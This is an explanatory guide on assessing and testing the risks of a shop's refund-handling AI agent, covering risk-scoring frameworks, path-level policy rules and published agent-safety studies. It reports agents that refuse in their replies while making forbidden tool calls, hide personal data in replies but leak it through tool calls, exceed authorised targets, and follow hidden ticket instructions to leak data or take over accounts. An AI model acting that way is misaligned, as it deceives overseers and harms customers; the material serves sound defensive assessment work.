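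*AURA* gives the example of an agent that signs users up for websites. The agent scores 0.58, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is just inside the middle band, so it confirms the e-mail address and checks the user's identity before submitting the form. The three highest ratings, 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, average 0.69. That average would have sent the decision to a person, but lower ratings for other dimensions brought the score down. The paper says AURA reduced unintended registrations and data leaks in this example but gives no figures.

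### TrustX's worst-score rule

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids this problem by letting the worst score decide. It rates the whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, reversibility and data sensitivity. It also averages the scores that apply, and sorts agents into three tiers:

- **High risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the user can only observe the agent.
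- **Medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Low risk:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.

An agent with an intermediate level of autonomy also moves up from low to medium if it is a borderline case.

The average doesn't affect the result of this formula, because it can't reach 1.5 unless some dimension already scores at least 2. The worst-score rule matters much more. In one of the paper's illustrations, a system that advises human decision-makers averages only 1.42 but counts as high-risk because it uses regulated data.

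The refund agent is also high-risk in this framework, because it works without real-time oversight. A $5 refund limit wouldn't change that, just as it wouldn't change the agent's autonomy level in the Berkeley profile. So the shop learns that the agent needs strict controls, which can include outside validation and board approval, but it doesn't learn which action to restrict.

Even the worst-score rule fails if the scores are wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* says transaction agents can make purchases and payments, and its rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet its illustrative transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and 1 for reversibility. The agent is therefore rated medium-risk, the same tier as a tool that only suggests code to a programmer. A 3 for action authority would have made it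 high-risk. The paper acknowledges that different users may score the same agent differently, but it reports no test of how often they do.

### Scoring four of the refund agent's actions

Rating each action separately, with the two ARC scores and a column for reversibility, solves most of these problems. GovTech's bands suit a large organisation, so the shop first has to adapt them. Under the original bands, a mistaken $200 refund and a $9,000 fraud would both score 2 for impact. The shop divides the dollar amounts in the bands by 100, so that a loss of $100 to $1,000 scores 3 and one of $1,000 to $10,000 scores 4. It scores likelihood by how often it expects a mistake: 5 means about daily, 4 weekly, 3 monthly, 2 yearly and 1 less than yearly.

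The frequencies below are invented. As before, about 1 percent of the 300 daily refunds are wrong, or 21 a week. The shop assumes 20 of these are for $20 and one is for $200. The agent opens the wrong account about once a day and closes the wrong one about once in five years. When the agent closes an account, the database erases the customer's warranty records that night, which costs the customer about $3,000.

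| Mistake | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong account | 1 | 5 | 5 | Nothing to undo |
| Refunding $20 wrongly | 2 | 5 | 10 | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Refunding $200 wrongly | 3 | 4 | 12 | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Closing the wrong account | 4 | 1 | 4 | Not after the first night |

Multiplying the scores ranks the account closure last, below reading the wrong account, even though reading by itself harms nobody. Reading can do harm in combination with other actions, which needs a separate assessment. Under the sample threshold for e-commerce, only the $200 refund needs controls.

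GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* multiplies impact by likelihood in its example of a fact-checking agent and keeps only risks that score above 9. That rule would add the $20 refund to the shop's list but still leave out the closure. It would also keep a severe risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, which scores 10, while the other GovTech guide's threshold of 3 on both scales would exclude it.

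### A rule for irreversible actions

The closure also ranks low when losses are measured in dollars. The wrong $20 refunds cost $20,800 a year and the wrong $200 refunds $10,400, while one $3,000 mistake every five years averages $600 a year. If the shop cared only about average losses, it would be right to deal with refunds first.

There are better reasons to treat the closure separately. The shop can spread the cost of bad refunds over thousands of sales, but one customer bears the whole loss of the warranties. An evening audit limits refund losses by stopping the next day's mistakes, but an audit after a closure can't restore that customer's records. The estimate of one closure in five years is also the least reliable number in the calculation. A faulty instruction or a successful attacker could make the agent close a thousand accounts in a day, which at $3,000 each would cost customers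 $3 million.

The shop therefore adds a rule that doesn't depend on likelihood. An action needs a control that takes effect before the agent acts if a mistake would have a severity of 3 or more and the shop probably couldn't undo it by the time anyone noticed. This covers the closure and the $200 refund. It leaves out the $20 refund, which the shop may never get back but can afford to lose. Without the minimum severity, the rule would apply to every refund and every e-mail, about 1,300 actions a day.

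GovTech's exception for an impact of 4 or more would also apply to the closure, but it can't replace a column for reversibility. GovTech's impact scale mentions only reversible harm to people at levels 3 and 4, and only major irreversible harm at level 5. A small but permanent harm, such as revealing a customer's address to a stranger, has no obvious level.

The words "by the time anyone noticed" matter in this rule. If the database kept the records of closed accounts for 90 days, the shop could reverse a closure during that period. But a customer who orders twice a year might not notice the mistake in time, so the shop would also have to review closures itself. With both changes, a closure would count as reversible, even though the agent would be the same.

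A company that ignores likelihood could spend a fortune preventing something that will almost certainly never happen. The shop can ignore likelihood here because the agent was never meant to close accounts and removing the permission costs almost nothing. When prevention is expensive, the company has to consider likelihood, and it should have better evidence than a guess.

### Where the numbers mislead

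Many likelihood scores are guesses based on publicity. ARC gives its coding agent a likelihood score of 4 for deleting data because Replit's agent had done so, although such failures are described in the same entry as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. ARC gives the research assistant a 2 for failures that nobody can audit, partly because there had been "no demonstrated failures so far".

GovTech's likelihood scale also doesn't specify a period. For the refund agent, an error rate of 0.1 percent means about five errors a day, so one assessor could score it 1 based on the rate and another could score it 5 based on the daily count. The shop should record the period and the source of each estimate, write "guess" where it has no data, and replace the guesses once it has tested the agent.

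Multiplying the scores can also rank risks wrongly, because the scores are ordinal, meaning they put risks in order without measuring the distance between them. On GovTech Singapore's scale, an increase in impact from 3 to 4 means roughly ten times the loss but raises the product by only a third. Suppose one risk has a 5 percent chance of costing $300,000 in a year, and another is almost certain to cost $5,000. The expected losses are $15,000 and about $5,000. But the first risk scores 8 (impact 4 × likelihood 2) and the second scores 10 (impact 2 × likelihood 5), so the smaller expected loss ranks higher. If the shop wants to multiply, it should use estimated dollars and frequencies, and keep the scores for sorting risks into rough groups.

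Averaging across actions can hide high scores, just as averaging across dimensions can. The refund agent's four severity scores average 2.5, below the threshold of 3, even though two of the actions reach it. Weighting the scores by how often the agent performs each action would lower the average further, because it reads accounts far more often than it closes them. In a study by Anthropic, its model Claude scored the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic warns that the reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest uses. The shop should report its worst rows and leave out the overall score.

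Finally, a company can shorten its list of relevant risks by raising the threshold, which the ARC paper openly allows. This is reasonable if the company can absorb more losses, but not if it has just run out of time. For the research assistant, raising the minimum likelihood from 4 to 5 would cut the published list from nine risks to four.

GovTech Singapore recommends trying the thresholds on two or three real systems and adjusting them if they miss critical risks or flag too many trivial ones. The company should then settle the thresholds before it scores a new agent, and anyone who wants to raise them should have to name the risks that would no longer be flagged. For the research assistant, one of the five risks dropped would be unqualified medical, financial or legal advice.

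## Assess sequences of actions

Scoring each action separately can miss harm that permitted actions cause only in combination, as in the leak through public forms. Similarly, a hidden instruction in a ticket could make the refund agent e-mail another customer's order history to an attacker without exceeding its permissions. Path-level assessment therefore rates sequences of actions as well as single ones.

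*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a check of single actions can miss. It has 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but in one of them the earlier steps make that action a breach of policy. In one pair, an agent sends out a copy of an order notice, which is a leak unless the agent has picked the verified contact for that order. An AI checker that saw only the final action caught 9 percent of the violations. When it also had the earlier steps and the relevant company records, it caught 96 percent. Cong and colleagues designed the final actions to look harmless, so a checker of single actions would probably miss less in ordinary work.

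### Rules that take the path into account

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) formalizes the idea by writing a path as a list of steps, P = (s₁, …, sₙ), and recording the type, input and output of each step. A step may be a call to the language model, a call to a tool, or a task the agent hands to another agent.

Before each new step, software outside the agent checks the proposed action against the organisation's rules. Each rule is a function:

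π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The number is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must give the same number, so an auditor can reproduce the decision.

When several rules apply, the software combines their results into one score:

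v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

Each (1 − π) is the chance that the action complies with one rule. Their product is the chance that it complies with all the rules, and 1 minus that product is the chance that it breaks at least one. Depending on the score, the software allows the action, pauses it or ends the task.

The organisation also sets a risk budget, B, for its whole fleet of agents. It adds up the scores of the current tasks, using the score at each task's last step, and tries to maximise useful work while keeping the expected total at or below B. With B = 0.1, it tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. The goal must include usefulness because the organisation could otherwise meet its budget by blocking everything.

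Ordinary access control is a special case in which the rule ignores the path. The rule returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it doesn't, whatever the agent has read before. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a bad action less likely but can't stop it, so it isn't a rule in this sense.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that access restrictions cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. This is correct, but a restriction can often prevent the same harm. If the refund agent can open only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, it cannot leak another customer's data, and the shop doesn't need a rule about the order of the agent's actions. Path rules are most useful when the agent needs all the permissions that are dangerous together.

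### The score for one e-mail

Suppose the shop rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 4 and gives addresses and order histories a 3. One of the example rules from Kaptein and colleagues covers data that leaves the organisation. When an agent proposes to send something outside, the rule takes the highest rating of any data the agent has encountered during the task and divides it by 4, the maximum. For the refund agent, the result is 3/4, or 0.75. For any action that sends nothing outside, the rule returns 0.

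A second rule scores the length of the path, rising steadily to 1 at a maximum that the organisation chooses. If the agent has made four tool calls and the maximum is 40, this rule returns 0.1. The combined score is:

v = 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775

If the shop blocks everything above 0.5, the software will stop the leak, but it will also stop the agent from telling customers about their refunds. An ordinary reply also scores 0.775, because the agent has to look up a customer's account before it replies and every customer is outside the company. At 1,000 e-mails a day, the shop would soon switch the rule off.

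The rule therefore also has to check the recipient. The shop could make it return 0 when the e-mail goes to the address on the ticket customer's account and the agent has opened no other account during the task. An ordinary reply would then score only 0.1, for the length of the path, while the leak would still score 0.775. But the inventory showed that the agent can change any customer's e-mail address. It could enter the attacker's address in the account and then write to that address, and the recipient would match. To prevent this, the rule should use the address on file when the ticket arrived.

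The length rule does little to prevent a leak. Osogami defends limits on length by arguing that if experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions have a very low risk, people can allow sequences of T. This assumes that a few actions together are not much riskier than each one alone. That may be reasonable for the catastrophes Osogami has in mind, but the refund agent can leak data in only three actions: reading a ticket, looking up an account and sending an e-mail. A limit on length is more useful for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop.

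### Faults in the combined score

The formula treats the rules as independent. For the two rules above, the resulting error is at most 0.075, because the true chance of breaking at least one lies between 0.75, if the length rule is broken only when the data rule is too, and 0.85, if they are never broken together. The error can be much larger with many rules. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, but if all twenty are broken in the same cases, the true chance is only 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues first write that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of rules, but later list such growth as an open problem. They sensibly advise organisations to only record a new rule's scores for a while before letting it block anything.

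More seriously, the budget counts only the score at the last step. Suppose the software lets the leak through, and the agent then looks up the account again to check that the refund arrived. The look-up sends nothing outside, so the data rule returns 0, and the length rule returns 5/40. The task enters the budget with a score of only 0.125 despite the leak. If the software instead blocks the e-mail and ends the task, no data leaves, but the last score remains 0.775, so the shop scores better by allowing the leak.

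An earlier violation stays in the score only if someone has written a rule that takes it into account. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the score already reflects the whole path because every rule can consider earlier steps, but their rule for outgoing data doesn't consider earlier violations. The shop should record the highest score among the steps the agent carried out, and count blocked attempts separately.

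The scores also need calibration: actions with a score of 0.75 should break the rule three times out of four. The shop got 0.75 by dividing one sensitivity level by another, which has nothing to do with how often such e-mails are leaks. Under the first version of the rule, a day's 1,000 ordinary replies would add up to 775 expected violations. To check the score, someone at the shop could read 200 e-mails that received it. If three of them broke the rule, the score should have been 0.015. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem and say that current software often treats the scores as signs of severity. The shop can't use a budget made up of such scores to estimate how many violations to expect.

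The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Kaptein and Khan also have a commercial interest, because both are affiliated with Kyvvu, which offers an engine for checking agents' paths and describes it as the paper's reference implementation.

The shop can avoid much of this trouble by using rules that return only 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise, so there are no probabilities to calibrate and independence doesn't matter. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to be of this kind.

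### Work backwards from forbidden combinations

The shop still has to decide which sequences to forbid, and it can't list them all. With the six kinds of action in the refund agent's inventory, there are 7,776 possible sequences of five steps and more than 60 million of ten, even before anyone considers which account or how much money. It is easier to start with the harm:

1. Name an outcome the shop can't accept.
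2. Find each action in the inventory that could complete it.
3. Ask what the agent must have read, changed or obtained beforehand, and which actions would provide it. Keep going back until you reach something an outsider can supply, such as the text of a ticket.
4. Check whether the agent has permission for every step. If it lacks one, the combination is impossible for now.
5. Remove or narrow the step the shop can most easily do without. If the agent needs all of them, write a rule that depends on the path.

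For the refund agent, this gives at least three combinations:

| Outcome | Steps it needs | Where to break it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives a customer's data | Read a ticket with a hidden instruction, look up another account, send an e-mail | Allow look-ups only of the ticket customer's account |
| A stranger takes over an account | Read such a ticket, replace the account's e-mail address; the shop's own system then sends the password reset | Remove the permission to change customers' details |
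| A customer gets back more than the order cost | Issue a refund, then issue more refunds for the same order | Add up all refunds on the order before paying another |

The shop can prevent the first two by narrowing permissions. The third needs a rule covering the sequence of actions, because issuing refunds is the agent's job. Five refunds of $200 on a single $200 order would cost the shop $1,000, although each one is within the limit. Some payment services may already refuse this, and the shop should test whether its own does.

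The severity score for each combination should reflect its outcome, not the average of its steps. Reading the wrong account scored 1 for severity, but the shop might score revealing a customer's address to a stranger as 3. Nobody can undo that disclosure, so the shop's rule for irreversible actions requires a control that takes effect beforehand.

Likelihood is harder to rate, and multiplying the likelihoods of the steps can give a figure that is far too low. The agent opens the wrong account on about one ticket in 1,000. Suppose it also e-mails the wrong address on one ticket in 1,000. If these were unrelated accidents, both would happen on one ticket in a million, or about once in three years. But an attacker's hidden instruction can cause both within a minute. The shop should therefore estimate how often someone will try the attack and how often the agent will follow the instruction.

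Working backwards finds only outcomes that somebody has thought of. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead blocks any action that doesn't fit the pattern of known legitimate runs. This might suit the refund agent, whose work is repetitive, and it could stop combinations that nobody has listed. It might also block unusual but proper work, such as freezing an account after a fraud, which the shop has to do once a year. The order of the tools wouldn't be enough to identify the leak, which uses the same tools in the same order as an ordinary reply. Agent-Sentry also looks at where each detail of a call came from, but the agent itself reports this, so the check isn't fully reliable.

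### How path rules perform in tests

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also tests a rule of this kind. The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. The software passes the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" from each step to any later step that depends on it. In five trials, an agent whose only protection was an instruction not to leak data sent secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With the rule in place, the agent never sent them, and it still completed all five harmless tasks.

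The harmless tasks were internal, however. If the shop copied the rule unchanged, it would block every reply to a customer, because every ticket comes from a stranger, every account is sensitive and every customer is outside the company. A larger test by Palumbo and colleagues, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times, shows how much such bluntness can cost. In all four versions below, the software also kept reminding the agent of the user's original request:

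| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only the tools that seem necessary for the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Path rules that check what the user asked for and where the target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Stricter path rules that block consequential actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Restricting the tools provided most of the protection, and it reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by only half as much as the better set of path rules did. This is another reason to narrow permissions first.

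Path rules do much better in customer service, where companies already have clear procedures. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies of a simulated airline and online shop into rules. Average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent at the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent at the shop, partly because blocked agents learned why and could correct themselves. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse at the airline.

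*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for rules about the sequence of actions, such as requiring an agent to identify the customer before opening an order. Compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The perfect scores follow from the design, since the software rejects every call that would break a rule. The rise in both models' task completion rates, by about four percentage points, is more informative.

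A list of forbidden actions would have caught few of the violations in *LEANGUARD* (2026). With no safeguard in place, the agents made 33 rule-breaking calls that changed something. Of these, 17 broke a rule about order and 14 a rule about the state of the records, while only three broke a simple prohibition (one call broke two kinds of rule). But strict rules can stop a lot of legitimate work. In another set of tests, LEANGUARD would have stopped at least one call in 76 percent of the harmless episodes, a slightly higher share than in the attacks, most often because the agent lacked the required authority.

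The software needs to work out what the earlier steps mean as well as have access to them. In the tests by Cong and colleagues, a rule that used all the earlier steps but didn't reconstruct the situation still missed 92 percent of the violations that depended on that situation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even the recipient is correct. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into report.csv, which it then sends to the auditor. To detect the problem, the software has to track where the file's contents came from. A monitor that did so caught 86 percent of the violations that built up over several steps, but only 20 percent without its record of earlier events. People need this history too, since reviewers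 who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests.

The refund agent could make the same mistake by including someone else's order in a message to the right customer, so the shop's rule should check whether the agent has opened any other account.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases where the fact that makes an action a violation isn't in the agent's path. For example, a customer may have told the shop by phone that her former partner still reads her old e-mail account. If an employee recorded this in a system the agent never opens, the agent's path will look normal even when it writes to that address. To catch this, the rule has to check the shop's records, and someone has to keep them up to date.

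*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that false alarms add up over a sequence of actions, as errors do. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the five checks on a ticket are independent, the software would interrupt 4.9 percent of the refund agent's tickets by mistake, or 49 a day. If the shop checked only the 300 refunds and 1,000 e-mails, it could expect about 13 false alarms a day. The AI checker used by Cong and colleagues cost $0.0028 per action and typically took 0.43 seconds, so 1,300 checks a day would cost less than $4.

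### When several agents work together

With more than one agent, the forbidden combination may be spread over several paths. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank in which one agent advises companies on deals and another trades. The bank must keep an information barrier between the two sides so that nobody trades on confidential news. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. If the answer contains related information from the trading side, the advisory agent holds information from both sides, even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions.

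To prevent this, the bank needs the shared record, Σ. Σ shows that the advisory agent has read data from one side of the barrier, so the rule returns 1 as soon as that agent proposes an action involving the other side. The record has to be current, but Kyvvu's system updates it with a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once. They also leave open how much of a second agent's path the first agent's record should include. At a minimum, they would include the highest sensitivity of the data the second agent read and any barriers it touched.

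The shop would face a small version of this problem if it added the fraud-checking agent, because that agent's answers may draw on payment histories that the refund agent can't open. The shop should give each answer the same sensitivity label as the most sensitive data used to produce it. It should also label the notes in the refund agent's memory, because a path covers only one task and won't show that an older note came from a stranger's ticket.

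Agents can also pass on each other's mistakes. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where one agent verifies new customers, a second approves credit and a third pays out the money. An attacker tricks the first into accepting invented people, the second trusts its verification, and the third pays. The last two agents work correctly, but from false information, so a check of only the third agent's actions would find a properly approved loan. The bank could prevent this by having the credit agent check identities against a source that the first agent can't change.

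Companies have long used separation of duties to prevent dangerous combinations of actions by employees, so that nobody controls a whole sensitive process alone. For instance, the person who adds a new supplier may not also pay it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes how companies now apply this to agents, and warns that it fails if agents can approve one another's requests. If the shop lets the fraud-checking agent approve refunds above $100 and both agents read the ticket, the same hidden instruction might deceive both, much as the "CEO" in Anthropic's office shop shared the shopkeeper's blind spots. The fraud-checking agent should therefore decide from the order and payment records without seeing the customer's text.

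There is some evidence that software can enforce approvals between agents. Palumbo and colleagues tested five agents that work together to study the side effects of drugs. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before searching a US government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved searches in 15 runs. When software enforced the rule, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Each approval covered only one agent in one session, so another agent couldn't reuse it.

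*SARC* (2026) compares its approach with the framework from Kaptein and colleagues, and adds a branching record of which agent did what when agents pass tasks to each other. A shop with two agents can manage with a shared ticket number in both logs. It should also repeat the backward search whenever it adds an agent, with all the agents' actions in one list, because the new agent may supply a missing step that had kept a combination from being possible.

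## Test the agent by what it does

Most of the likelihood scores in the shop's assessment are still guesses. To get better ones, the shop has to let the agent work through realistic tickets somewhere it can't do any damage, and count how often each action goes wrong.

Graders can judge each chatbot reply on its own, but each step the refund agent takes depends on what the tools returned at the previous step, so the tester has to run the whole product. The payment limit and customer database are outside the language model, so testing the model alone can't show whether the agent exceeds the limit or misreads the database.

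### Run the product in a copy of its surroundings

For the refund agent, a test could go as follows:

1. Copy the product as customers will meet it, with the same model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Fill the database with invented customers, use the payment service's test mode, and set up a mail server that stores every message and delivers none.
2. Block all other connections and remove every live password. Then try to make a real payment and send a real e-mail from inside the copy, to confirm that both fail.
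3. Write the tickets. Some should be a random sample of last month's, with the names changed. Others should be awkward, such as a customer with two similar orders, or hostile, with instructions hidden in the text. A few should be impossible to solve within the rules, so that the right answer is to pass them to staff.
4. Record every tool call with its details, what came back, whether the software allowed it, and the state of the records before and after.
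5. Grade the result and the means separately.
6. Reset everything between runs, but also run some long series without clearing the memory, because a note from one ticket can affect the next.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly advises companies to test the connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model, and to log authorisation decisions.

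The fifth step might produce grades like these:

| What the agent did | Result | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the customer and paid the $40 owed | Pass | Pass |
| Opened three other customers' accounts, then paid the $40 owed | Pass | Fail |
| Tried to pay $400, was blocked, then passed the ticket to staff as it should have done at once | Pass | Fail (blocked attempt) |
| Turned down a valid claim without using any tool | Fail | Pass |

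The last row is a reminder to include plenty of ordinary tickets, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

Ready-made benchmarks can't replace testing on the shop's own tickets. *AgentHarm* (2024), for example, tests whether agents will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that such benchmarks don't help developers find the full range of risks in their own applications. They are more useful for choosing a model and for checking whether a model that refuses harmful requests in chat will also refuse them when it has tools.

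### Does safety in chat carry over?

In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for chat and one for a browser agent. For example, they asked the chatbot to write an e-mail persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and asked the browser agent to write the e-mail and send it to a given address. They built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tasks couldn't affect real people. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12 of the tasks in chat and 74 as a browser agent. The number rose from 1 to 22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell from 23 to 10 for Meta's Llama 3.1. When people reworded the requests to get round the refusals, the GPT-4o browser agent attempted 98.

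Those models are long out of date, but newer studies still find a gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools. A run counted as unsafe if it included any of 20 forbidden actions, such as changing a record without the required approval. Once they had tools, the models made unsafe calls on between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was in the middle at 23 percent.

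The second version of each request named the tools to use, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. But *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the model the same and changed only the format, from chatbot to agent. The refusal rate fell from 58 to 3 percent.

Other studies find a much smaller difference. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. With tools, the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest share without tools, it rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

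The size of the gap depends partly on the scaffolding. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models inside five published research agents, sending each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help at least once on 2 percent of the requests. The figure was also 2 percent inside the agent STELLA, but 24 percent inside Biomni and 72 percent inside DrugAgent. None of the five agents made the newer GPT-6-Luna more willing to answer a direct request. But when an automated attacker kept rewording the request in response to earlier answers, GPT-6-Luna's rate rose from 2 percent on its own to between 8 and 30 percent inside the agents. The researchers don't know which part of the scaffolding is responsible. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the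 tools or the software connecting them changes.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's words can also contradict its actions within a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models as agents in regulated fields such as finance and employment. Most of the requests tried to manipulate the agent into retrieving or exporting protected data. The researchers varied one paragraph of the agent's instructions. It was missing in some runs, told the agent to check its authority before calling a tool in others, and told it to use tools freely in the rest. The table gives the percentage of runs without any forbidden call:

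| Model | No extra paragraph | Told to check its authority | Told to use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

When GPT-5.2 was told to use tools freely, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79 percent) it had also made a forbidden tool call. Claude did so in 7 percent of the runs it refused. In some runs, GPT-5.2 blacked out personal data in its reply but included the actual values in its tool calls, so a grader who read only the replies would have passed those runs.

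Some of these agents may have read the data before refusing to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira can't rule this out, because they graded only the message after all the tool calls. Such an agent would already have opened records it had no right to see. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) likewise finds models refusing a request in their reply after they had already made the tool call.

Claude's lead in the first column is also less impressive than it looks, because it used no tools in 74 percent of those runs. For all six models, only 11 to 24 percent of runs with at least one tool call were free of forbidden calls. DeepSeek also avoided tools, which explains most of its odd result in the last column: it made fewer calls after being told to make more. Gupta and colleagues found the same with Command R 7B, the model with the smallest gap. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests,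 and all of those calls were unsafe, but it also called one for only 40 percent of harmless requests. A shop that chose its model by counting forbidden calls might end up with an agent that rarely uses its tools.

The instructions made a large difference for every model, so the shop should test its agent with the exact text it will use. But neither the instructions nor blocking forbidden calls solved the problem. When software blocked the calls, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The shop should therefore count blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the agent tries to overpay twenty times a day and the software stops it each time, the shop loses no money, but it could if somebody changes the software.

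Some agents behave better than a simple check would suggest. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Some accepted a harmful task at the first step but refused partway through, so a test of the first step alone made them look worse than they were. Four openly available agents never refused. An agent that refuses may also comply later. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 went on to complete the harmful task after 8 percent of its initial refusals, and Mistral Large 3 after 60 percent. For a shop whose customers keep asking for money, how often an agent complies after refusing may matter more than how often it refuses at first.

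Nearly all these studies are about users with bad intentions. They are a strong reason not to rely on a chat rating, but the shop can't learn from them how often its agent will mishandle an honest customer's ticket.

### What developers now report

Several developers' system cards now include tests of agents, and many of the results have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All 200 prompt injection attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives the corresponding figure for the later Claude Mythos Preview as 0.43 percent. In a browser, again without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80 percent of tests and against Mythos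 Preview in 1 of 148.

OpenAI has measured how often its models exceed their authority. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also says that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or give itself excessive access. But Socket points out that the system card also describes tests by outsiders in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain free software.

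Newer models don't improve on every measure. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol acted without its users' authorisation more often than GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. Scores can also vary with how an attack arrives. Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting injections that arrived through connectors but 0.910 for those through function calls. The refund agent's tools may well work through function calls, so the shop should look for the function-call score rather than an overall one.

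A model's safety scores in chat can also change without a similar change in its scores as an agent. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. As an agent, it refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as they did.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the shop runs 300 randomly chosen tickets through the agent and finds no wrong refunds. If the true rate of wrong refunds is *p* per ticket and the runs are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is 4.9 percent. The shop can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent, but it can't rule out lower rates. At 1,000 tickets a day, a rate just under 1 percent means nearly ten wrong refunds a day on average.

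In general, the highest rate still compatible with *n* clean runs is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 divided by *n*:

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Bad tickets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

So the shop needs almost 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. If one run fails, the shop needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

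The cost of running the model is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for roughly 17,500 short runs, or less than a cent each. The refund agent may cost more per ticket, but most of the money will go to writing the tickets and grading the results.

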